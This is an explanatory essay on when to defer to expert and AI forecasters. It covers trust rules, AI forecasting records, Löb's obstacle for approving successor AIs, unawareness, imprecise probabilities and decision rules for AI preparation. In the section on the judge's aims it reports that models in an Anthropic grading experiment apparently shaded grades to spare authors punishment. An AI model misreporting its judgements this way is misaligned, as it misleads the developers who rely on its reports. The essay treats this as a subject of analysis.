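A planner who wants a probability for one of these scenarios can estimate it herself or use a better judge's estimate. People routinely defer to weather forecasters this way. Deferring gets harder when the judge doubts her own reliability, or when nobody will know for years whether she was right.

### The simple rule

The most natural rule is to copy the expert. If x is the expert's probability for some claim q, then

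P(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this form for a person's own future opinions, and in 1988 Haim Gaifman used it to define what it means to treat someone as an expert. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) applies the rule to a local weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, his is 60% too.

Copying the forecaster means trusting both her information and her judgement, and either can be faulty. She may have all the data but be drunk, or she may be sober but not know that the client has been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case, Elga says, the client should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. The client can easily do this with an AI adviser by including the missing fact in the question.

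Even a good forecaster doesn't deserve complete deference. If she announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her clients should conclude that she had gone mad. This rule is sensible for weather forecasters but hard to apply to a judge far more capable than the client, because that judge's correct answers may sound just as odd. An 11th-century householder might well have found an air conditioner as absurd as a rain of eggplants.

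### Experts who doubt themselves

The simple rule also fails when experts are unsure that they are the right people to follow. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts "modest". One of their small models can be told as a story about two economists, Ann and Ben. A client wants to follow whichever of them is the better judge, but does not know which it is. To keep things simple, suppose there are only two possibilities:

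- Ann is the better judge and prices will rise
- Ben is the better judge and prices will fall

The client gives each possibility 50%. Ann gives the first 90%, and Ben gives the second 80%.

Suppose the client learns that Ann is the better judge. Under the simple rule, the client must copy all Ann's opinions, including Ann's 10% doubt that she is the better judge. But the client has learned that she is, so the client's own doubt must be zero. Nobody can follow the rule consistently while allowing that the expert may doubt she is the better judge.

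Several philosophers have proposed repairing this rule by adopting the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Ann would then be certain that prices will rise, and so would the client. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired rule is too permissive. If the numbers are changed so that the better judge, whoever it is, gives 80% to the wrong possibility, either economist would correct the mistake on learning who the better judge is. The repaired rule therefore still counts the client as deferring, yet anyone who bet on the possibility the better judge thought more likely would lose every time.

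### Letting the judge decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring that she make your decisions, using her probabilities and your aims. In the original story, a client who bets £10 at even odds on whether prices will rise or fall expects to break even. If Ann, the better judge, places the bet, it always wins, even though she doubts herself.

They then looked for a rule about opinions that matches this rule about decisions. They call it total trust:

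E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

X is a quantity, such as a company's profit, or an event that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. E is the client's estimate of X, the average of its possible values weighted by her probabilities. If she learns only that the expert's estimate is t or more, her estimate should also be t or more. This rule must hold for every quantity X and every threshold t.

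Their main theorem is that a client totally trusts an expert exactly when she would let the expert make any decision for her, whatever the options. One direction of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose total trust fails, so that for some quantity X and threshold t, the client's estimate of X would stay below t even if she learned that the expert's was at least t. Now suppose the choice is between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just under t. The expert takes X when her estimate is high, and in those cases the client expects X to pay less than the fixed sum. So the client would rather take the fixed sum than let the expert choose.

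Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. That result covers measures that score one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures that score all of someone's opinions together.

In practice, people usually trust someone on only one subject, and the same test works there. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. On her own, the client would pay at most £50 for the ticket. The table compares two forecasters who could decide for her. Each forecaster gives the higher of two forecasts on half the days.

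| Forecaster | What she says | How often it then rains | Average gain, ticket at £60 | Average gain, ticket at £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% or 30% | 90% or 10% | £15 | £0 (never buys) |
| Overconfident | 90% or 10% | 70% or 30% | £5 | −£5 |

The cautious forecaster breaks the simple rule, because the client should believe 90% when she says 70%. But she passes the test of total trust, and the client loses nothing by letting her decide at any price. The overconfident forecaster fails the test. Letting her decide helps the client at £60 but harms them at £80. The client should still listen to her, because someone who knows her record can read her 90% as 70%, buy at £60 and refuse at £80. Clients of a biased expert should often correct her forecast and make the decision themselves.

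### How good AI forecasters are

A client could now apply this test to the records of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on a changing set of questions against forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February the median superforecaster on the institute's expert panel had expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

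On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for about $2,000, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, Metaculus's own forecasters had given a 15% chance that any bot would win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

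Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed what these results mean. It has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) mainly objects that ForecastBench does not compare people and machines directly. The superforecasters answered their questions two years earlier, largely alone and with little chance to revise. AI systems answer new questions, and the institute that runs the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. Randomised trials have found that teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. The institute also tests many systems, so one may beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

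The Metaculus Cup compares people and machines live, though its human entrants need not be the world's best, and luck matters a lot over about fifty questions. The start-up Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup and stood about 40th partway through the summer one. Telling the Future (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Good Judgment pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had led the machines by a large margin in every quarterly contest, but within months Wilson's summer results showed a lead within the margin of error. People and machines seem nearly equal on questions that close within a few months. How much better AI can get depends on how close people already are to the limit of what anyone can predict.

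Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and it only matched the market. In explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting, when they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s.

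Copying a good market price is a respectable way to be accurate, but it gives a client nothing she could not look up, and it doesn't work for questions that have no market. Some AI forecasters evidently do more than copy, since they make money by betting against the price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Newspapers report such stories because the bets paid off, so the stories show that some systems can beat a market, but not how many can.

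The objection about long-range questions has no good answer yet. Nobody has had a competent AI forecaster for long enough to score its five-year forecasts, and Cup questions close within four months.

### Questions outside the record

Planners usually want to know what will happen if they do something, and the AI forecasters have a weaker record on such conditional questions. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on ordinary questions and on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The systems did significantly worse on the conditional ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

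A planner may not learn from a correct conditional forecast what her action would cause. Suppose a forecaster says that the economy will probably be worse next year if the opposition wins this year's election. That could be true because a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition, in which case its victory does no harm. Each real election happens only once, so nobody can check a forecast of what the opposition's victory would cause. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like.

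Forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress. Early in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. If a forecaster's estimates on one subject are systematically too low, a client who knows the direction of the error can correct for it, as with the overconfident weather forecaster. Telling the AI to pretend that it expects fast progress does not work, because it gives higher numbers for everything to do with AI without working through what fast progress would imply.

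People are tempted to decide that a question lies outside a judge's competence only after they hear an unwelcome answer. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The start-up FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement have put a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty. Alexander did not give up hope, because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, but he admitted that this was "a bad look".

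Elga argues that two equally good judges who disagree about which horse won a race can't each reasonably be 70% confident of being right, because each would then gain evidence of being the better judge merely by disagreeing, which is absurd. Alexander has a reason not to defer to the forecasters that doesn't depend on the disagreement, which is their poor record on AI. But a treaty is at least partly a matter of diplomacy, on which their record is good. He could test his reason by asking whether he would have excluded the treaty question before he saw the answers, though he did choose to ask it.

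### Approving a successor

Builders of AI face a harder version of the problem, because they have to approve a judge before it has a track record. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a mind whose exact decisions one cannot foresee. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way when they decided to run it, relying on what they knew about how it searched for moves. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an AI system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

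Suppose an agent takes an action only when it has proved the action safe in T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same requirement. The agent cannot list what the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe in T is safe. This guarantee seems trivial, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

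A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. If T can prove "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T can already prove S. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. T can show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of S. Anyone who had proved L could also prove that they had done so, and L itself would then give them S.
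3. By assumption, T proves that if S is provable, S is true. Together with step 2, this means T proves that if L is provable, S is true.
4. That is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
5. T can therefore prove that L is provable, and S follows.

An agent can prove that its successor's proof of an action's safety would be trustworthy only if the agent can already prove that the action is safe. To guarantee this for every action, the agent would have to prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

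The agent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, and giving its successor plain T. But the successor then has to give its own successor a system weaker than T, and after enough generations the system is too weak to be of much use. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* finds that an agent can have trouble trusting later agents even when they closely resemble it and it knows in advance which ones will follow.

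The obstacle matters less to anyone who will accept a high probability of safety. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he lost interest in Löb's approach for this reason. He is one of the few people still working on the problem, and he uses logical induction, a market-based theory of reasoning with limited computing power. *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, describes the current version of his work. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI's progress, and the task is to find out when the first should trust the second. He thinks the theory is a long way from giving concrete advice.

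### Answers that can be checked

Often nobody needs to trust the successor, because it can supply evidence that a weaker judge can check. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), proposes that a self-modifying program should have to attach a proof that each change preserves the properties its owners care about. A small checking program, which people can inspect line by line, then accepts or rejects the change. The agent in the previous example wanted to approve all its successor's proofs in advance, whereas the checker examines each one as it arrives, so users need to trust only the checker.

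Because a proof checker could verify it, mathematicians could accept OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication without first deciding how far to trust its author. The checker guarantees only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. For example, a proof that a program never sends data to an unlisted address doesn't protect the data if the list includes an attacker's address.

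A client can learn how reliable a judge is from the results of its forecasts, even though the forecasts come without proofs. If the overconfident weather forecaster says 90% on 20 days, it should rain on about 14 of them. If the 90% were accurate, it would rain on 14 or fewer of those days only about 1% of the time, so 20 days are usually enough to expose the problem. Judging forecasts of rare events takes much longer. Among 100 questions like Alexander's treaty, a true rate of 1% would produce one "yes" on average and a rate of 2.2% about two, so the client could not tell which forecaster was better.

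Alexander also asked FutureSearch's system whether a project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance, and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Readers can check the sources now, which would catch invented facts but not poor judgement about what the facts imply. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both systems probably use models from the same few companies and draw on many of the same web pages, so they could easily make the same mistake.

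Some advice will never be tested. If a government follows an AI adviser's suggestion and no war breaks out, nobody will know whether one would have happened otherwise. The government then has only the adviser's record on other questions, and has to assume that it applies to this one. When the decision can wait, it may be better to leave it to later advisers with longer records.

### What the judge wants

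Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney. Their theory has the expert choose the option that best serves the client's aims, and it uses the probabilities the expert actually holds. A judge who has other aims, or who reports probabilities they don't hold, can be far more accurate than the client and still be a bad person to defer to.

Scoring rules give some protection against dishonest forecasts. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by saying 70%. But the penalty for a convenient lie can be tiny. Suppose a judge thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing but says 1% because they want the government to build it. Their expected score is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for an honest answer. A judge who cared at all about the dam would accept the worse score, and there is no penalty for lying on a question that will never be scored.

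A long, accurate record doesn't settle whether to defer to a judge, because it may consist of questions whose answers did not matter to the judge. Alexander argues that AI forecasters are at least not after the client's money, unlike traders on prediction markets, who may exploit loose wording in a question. But some of the companies behind these forecasters bet on those markets. AI systems can also shade their answers because of the consequences, as the models in Anthropic's grading experiment seem to have done to spare authors punishment. A developer who took those grades as the models' honest opinion of the transcripts would have been wrong, however well the models could tell good work from bad.

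## Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even an honest judge can give probabilities only to possibilities that somebody has thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper argued on similar grounds that nobody can predict the course of history. He set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a polemic against theories that claimed to have found laws of historical development. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, lists its five steps, of which the first three do most of the work:

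1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

Popper thought the second step of his argument convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had worked out how the internet would operate, that would have been part of what was known in 1957. This is close to Vinge's principle, with future people in place of the grandmaster. Popper still allowed that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. His argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

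The physicist David Deutsch wrote, in a passage quoted in noah's notes' *The Unknowable Future*, that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he gives the example of forecasting the future of energy in 1900. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce power, so no forecast could have included nuclear power stations. Someone who somehow knew they were coming might still have wrongly predicted that they would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear energy.

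Deutsch accepts forecasts that follow from a good explanation. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He calls forecasts without one "prophecy", and rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

### Knowing that a discovery will come

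According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know the answers they do not know. The professor's argument is no evidence that the exam contains any such questions. The article says the future probably holds many surprises, but only because the past did.

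It also mentions the more familiar reply that people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. There is now a clearer example from AI. Demis Hassabis came close to predicting the date when AI would first solve a Millennium Prize problem, though he did not have the proof. Someone who forecast that "one of the leading AI companies" would find the proof would also have been correct.

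Deutsch's claim about probabilities is harder to defend than Popper's argument. AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, though the score depended on training methods that few of them could have described. Deutsch himself admires Andrei Amalrik's essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which reasoned from the Soviet system's weaknesses and missed the date of its collapse by seven years.

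These forecasts worked because the forecasters had a complete list of possible results. A test score must be between 0 and 100%, and a state either survives or doesn't. The club player is unaware of most of the grandmaster's ideas, but she knows the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw. Deutsch's energy forecaster, by contrast, was missing one of the possible outcomes. Not knowing how an outcome will come about often does little harm to a structural forecast, but leaving out a possible outcome can ruin it.

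A forecaster can still give a probability to "some technological solution that does away with problem X". Commenters in the forum thread *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, which discusses a talk Deutsch gave in 2011, thought this was an easy way round the difficulty. But such a vague forecast gives planners little to act on. Someone who predicted "a major new source of energy" in 1900 would have been right, but would have had no reason to plan for radioactive waste.

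Deutsch also holds that attempts to forecast the unknowable tend to be pessimistic, presumably because problems are easier to foresee than their solutions. One commenter objected that people who know which way their estimates are biased should adjust them until they can no longer tell. This is sound advice, but it doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be.

### How unawareness differs from a low probability

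Forecasters in 1900 gave nuclear power no probability, not even a low one, because they had not thought of it. By 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel, so his readers could consider them. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", which amounts to giving it a very low probability. A low probability can be revised upward, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who read a report of Rutherford's speech, disagreed with him and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

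A probability of zero doesn't represent unawareness either. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. But people who are unaware of a possibility can come to believe it as soon as somebody mentions it, so being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero.

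Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) defines a person as aware of a possibility if she could take account of it in a decision without collecting more evidence or thinking further. Under this definition, both early industrialists, who had no idea that their smoke could warm the planet, and somebody who forgets to consider her health when choosing a career are unaware.

Their main example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the prickly pear, a foreign cactus, was overrunning the land. A conservationist wonders whether to release a moth that may eat it. She could perfectly estimate the chance that the moth will eat the cactus and still overlook the possibility that it will also eat native plants. In reality, the moth destroyed the cactus without becoming a pest, but the cane toad, which Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles, did become one.

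Cleverer opponents make such gaps more likely, since an agent that is strongly uncontainable acts on facts the forecaster does not have.

### A place for "something else"

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all, "none of the above", with its own probability. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a woman sees her husband go into her best friend's house on an evening when he had said he would be working late. With numbers added, she might give 60% to an affair, 30% to the two being just friends, and 10% to something else.

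The catch-all keeps her from being overconfident, but it complicates learning. Suppose the friend avoids her the next day, which she thinks 20% likely if there is an affair and 10% likely if they are just friends. To update, she also needs the chance of being avoided if the truth is "something else", and she cannot estimate that for an explanation she has not thought of. If that chance is x, the new probability of an affair is

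0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1x)

which is 80% if x is 0 and 48% if x is 1. The ratio between the two explanations she has thought of does not depend on x. An affair was twice as likely as friendship and is now four times as likely.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense as a general model, because to know what "everything else" covers, a person would have to grasp the whole set of possibilities, including the ones she can't describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle this, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions within the possibilities one already had. On this view, the woman already had "something else" as a possibility and later learns to divide it up.

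In some settings, data can determine how large the catch-all should be. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Turing. Suppose a naturalist has trapped 200 moths, and ten of them are the only examples of their species. The chance that the next moth will belong to a species she has not caught before is about 10/200, or 5%, because any of those ten would have been new to her if she had caught it last. This works only if the next moth comes from the same population as the others. New technologies don't meet that condition, but a planner can do something similar with old plans by counting how often the decisive event was on nobody's list.

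### When a new possibility turns up

A second friend now suggests that the two were planning a surprise party for the woman's birthday. The table shows two ways to account for this possibility.

| Explanation | Before | Party taken out of "something else" | All old figures halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affair | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Just friends, and no party | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Planning a party | not considered | 8% | 50% |
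| Something else | 10% | 2% | 5% |

The first method can never give the party more than 10%, because the catch-all had only 10%. That is plainly too low if her birthday is next week. The second method gives the new explanation as much probability as it warrants and reduces everything else in proportion.

Shrinking in proportion is the idea behind Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule is that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old, incompatible possibilities should survive the discovery. With P for the probabilities before it and P₊ for those afterwards:

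P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The two economists derived the rule from people's choices among bets. If hearing about a new outcome gives people no reason to change their preferences among bets on the old ones, the ratios between the old outcomes' probabilities have to stay the same.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the discovery is itself evidence about the old possibilities. People who plan a party together are just friends, so the probability that "they are just friends" is now 15% + 50%, or 65%, against 30% for an affair, which was originally twice as likely. Their historical example is the speed of light. Before Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists could already ask whether everyone would measure the same speed, however fast they were moving. Becoming aware of his theory, and then accepting it, changed how likely they thought each answer was.

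Defenders can reply that "just friends" used to mean "just friends, and no party", which is still half as likely as an affair. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since the woman would say that she had been wondering about the same thing all along. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two stages that get conflated in this dispute. People first work out how their old claims relate to the new possibility, and only then spread their probabilities over the result. Here the woman would first notice that a party implies friendship, and could then keep the old ratio for the explanations she originally had in mind. That seems the best way to use the rule, and it is a sensible default provided that she has checked whether the discovery favours one of the old explanations.

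Planners sometimes know that they are likely to be surprised. Steele and Stefánsson discuss proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, whose supporters admit that science can't yet predict the global effects. A planner can't list the effects nobody has thought of, but she may know that closer study of such schemes usually raises her estimate of the chance of serious harm, say from 10% to 20%. If so, she should raise her estimate now. This extends van Fraassen's rule that current opinions should match expected future ones to cases where the change will come from ideas she has not had yet.

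Karni and Vierø (2016) built a model that assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist. They show that a person with consistent preferences can act as if she had such figures, but the model doesn't help her decide what the figures should be.

### One number or many

The woman could as easily have given her catch-all 5% or 20%. In 2010 the philosopher James Joyce argued that evidence often justifies no single number. His example is a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Many Bayesians would treat every possible bias as equally likely, which makes every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely too. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce questioned whether knowing nothing about a coin could support such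 a specific claim.

He preferred imprecise probabilities, which represent belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact probabilities, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If their figures for the catch-all run from 5% to 20%, she believes its probability is below 25% but has no view on whether it is above 10%. The ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, but this matters less because a range commits her to less than a single figure would.

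Adam Elga objected in the same year that such a person can throw away money. Suppose her probabilities for some claim run from 10% to 80%, and she knows that she is about to be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- the first pays her $15 if the claim is false and costs her $10 if it is true
- the second pays her $15 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false

Consider two bets on the same event. The first wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability p for the event values the first bet at 15 − 25p dollars and the second at 25p − 10. The first is attractive if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so she always wants at least one of them. A forecaster who relies on a committee may find it divided about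 both. A member who says 80% expects to lose $5 on the first bet, and a member who says 10% expects to lose $7.50 on the second. If the forecaster is free to refuse bets that split the committee, she may refuse each in turn and miss a certain $5.

One reply is that she should choose between plans. Every member of the committee prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so she can rule out refusing both. Elga had anticipated this reply and objected that it requires a person who has refused the first bet to accept the second, while someone with the same beliefs who was never offered the first may refuse the second. The past refusal affects neither person's winnings, so he saw no reason for it to matter. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered in 2014 that he was demanding too much of people who make choices in sequence.

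Elga's case shows that imprecise probabilities need some rule for combining decisions. But anyone who knows that both bets are coming can easily avoid the loss by considering them together. The danger is greater in government, where one ministry may reject a policy and, months later, another may reject the policy that would have insured against the first one's failure, each with a good reason.

### Cluelessness

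Unlisted possibilities matter most to people who care about all the consequences of their actions, however distant. The philosopher James Lenman illustrated the difficulty in 2000 with a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and nobody today knows whether an ordinary kindness will have a comparable result. Effects on who is born do not fade with time, because each descendant's life changes others. This is a problem for the reply, which people sometimes make, that the effects of an action fade like ripples on a pond.

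Hilary Greaves (2016) argued that many such cases are harmless. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant or prevent it, and there is no reason to expect one more than the other. The possibilities cancel out, so the person can decide by the visible benefit. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. Cluelessness is complex when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving people bed nets saves children from malaria, but it also changes the size of the population, which affects incomes, politics and the environment in some good ways and some bad.

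A small amount of imprecision is enough to cause trouble. Say that an action certainly does 1 unit of good now and will also do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm later, with probability p of good. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

In a simple example, an action has a visible benefit of 1, and later effects worth +1,000 with probability p and −1,000 otherwise. If p is exactly 50%, the later effects cancel and the expected value is 1. If the forecaster knows only that p is between 49% and 51%, the expected value could be anywhere from −19 to +21. The visible benefit settles the choice only if the forecaster can rule out every p below 49.95%.

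Andreas Mogensen applied this reasoning to charity in 2021. He used imprecise probabilities and a permissive rule, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability assignment considered. He concluded that someone who counts all effects equally may have no grounds to prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants the wishes of sick children.

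In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness makes the problem much worse. An impartial altruist has to compare the total consequences of her options, including consequences nobody has thought of. Suppose she considers campaigning for a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety researchers and governments more time. It could also come too early to teach anyone much about dangerous systems, let chips and better methods accumulate and cause a sudden jump afterwards, or hold back only the careful developers. After long thought she might say "probably helpful" if pressed, but still find that answer arbitrary. She can't assume that the effects she has missed cancel out, because that would be a precise claim about things she doesn't know. DiGiovanni concluded that her estimate of the overall effect should be indeterminate, with no best guess even about whether it is good or bad.

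His argument depends on there being no evidence about which way the missing considerations point, not on the far future being unimportant or people being lazy about evidence. Such a lack of evidence is plausible for effects over centuries, but much less so for effects over a few years, on which forecasters have a record.

### Does acting reveal a number?

The obvious objection is that she has to act, and whether she campaigns or stays at home, she has in effect bet on one answer. A commenter on Deutsch's talk made the point with a forced wager. If she must take one side of a bet on a claim, she will switch sides at some point as the odds change. He argued that this point is her probability, whether or not she admits to having one.

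The wager makes her give a number, but it may mean very little. If she would have switched at 40% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, with nothing learned in between, neither figure is much use in a calculation that multiplies it by millions of lives. New evidence can also help distinguish real indifference from having no view. Someone who thinks a pause is exactly as likely to help as to harm should be swayed by any slight new evidence. In DiGiovanni's example, a public letter in favour of a pause grows from about 34,000 signatories to 40,000. If she gives some weight to the signatories' opinion but the extra names leave her as undecided as before, she did not really think the probability was 50%.

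She can also choose on other grounds. DiGiovanni suggests narrowing the options by their total effects only as far as the evidence allows, then turning to considerations that don't depend on the far future, such as a duty to help end a present atrocity or a rule against causing harm. This answers the objection that people who refuse to give a number can't decide what to do. But the choice then rests on moral views that a strict impartial altruist may not hold.

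Better evidence supports stating precise numbers, though it covers only short periods. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took more than 800,000 forecasts from the tournament that produced the superforecasters and rounded them into a few broad bands, like the phrases "likely" and "very likely", which made them less accurate. Many of the forecasters would probably have struggled to justify 65% over 60%, but the difference carried information. So the feeling that a number is arbitrary is a poor reason to withhold it on a question that will close within a year or so. Nobody has run the same test on forecasts of effects over centuries, and the results would come too late to help anyone who has to choose now.

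## Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners who cannot agree on probabilities may still agree on what could happen and roughly how bad each result would be. The table gives invented losses for three policies a government might consider when deciding how much to prepare for advanced AI. Each loss includes the cost of preparing and the harm that the preparations fail to prevent.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Progress is steady | Progress is rapid |
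|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |

No policy is best in every column. If people agreed on the probabilities, the government could multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the lowest total. If the chances of stalled, steady and rapid progress are 70%, 25% and 5%, the expected losses are 30.5 for full preparation, 16.25 for preparing in stages and 15 for waiting, so the government should wait. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, the expected losses are 31, 21 and 26 in the same order, so it should prepare in stages. Well-informed people's estimates for AI differ by much more than these two sets of probabilities do.

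### Guarding against the worst result

Abraham Wald's rule favours the option whose worst result is least bad, and it needs no probabilities. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) studies this rule by treating a decision as a game against nature. The worst losses for the options in the table are 40, 60 and 100, so the rule favours full preparation, which has the lowest.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, called Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 passage quoted in slides from cemmap, a British research centre for economic statistics. He complained that people who follow the rule may act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect. Suppose new research convinces every adviser that the chance of rapid progress is one in a million. The rule still favours full preparation as long as the rapid-progress column stays in the table. The size of the advantage doesn't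 matter either. If full preparation lost 59 under rapid progress instead of 40, its worst loss would be only one point lower than the staged policy's. The rule would still favour full preparation, although it loses 20 points more than the staged policy if progress stalls.

The person who lists the futures therefore has a lot of influence. Suppose an adviser adds a future in which a would-be dictator seizes the powerful agency that the government set up to prepare for AI. In that future, full preparation loses 150, preparing in stages loses 120, and waiting loses 110. Waiting is now the best option under Wald's rule.

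Puppe and Schlag (2006) studied when planners may leave out such a column. John Milnor had shown in 1954 that a short list of axioms leads to the worst-case rule, but Puppe and Schlag found that his result holds only if the possible payoffs in different futures overlap. Every policy does worse in the dictator's future than any policy does in the others, so ignoring that future would be consistent with Milnor's axioms. This is of little help to many people who plan for AI, because they care most about futures in which everything goes badly.

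The charge of pessimism is weaker when the planner faces an opponent, because a hostile agent would look for the column in which a policy does worst. KataGo's strong average results, for example, did not protect it from the ring attack. A planner who thinks that a smarter system may work against her has good reason to judge her defences by their weakest point. The table does not involve an opponent, since its only uncertainty is the pace of AI progress.

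### Regret

Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, based on regret. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) explains it. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved there. If progress stalls, for example, waiting is the best policy and loses nothing, so full preparation has a regret of 30.

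| Policy | Regret if progress stalls | If steady | If rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

Savage's rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is preparing in stages. The rule works better for the would-be dictator future because every policy does badly there, so the regrets are only 40, 10 and 0, and preparing in stages remains the choice.

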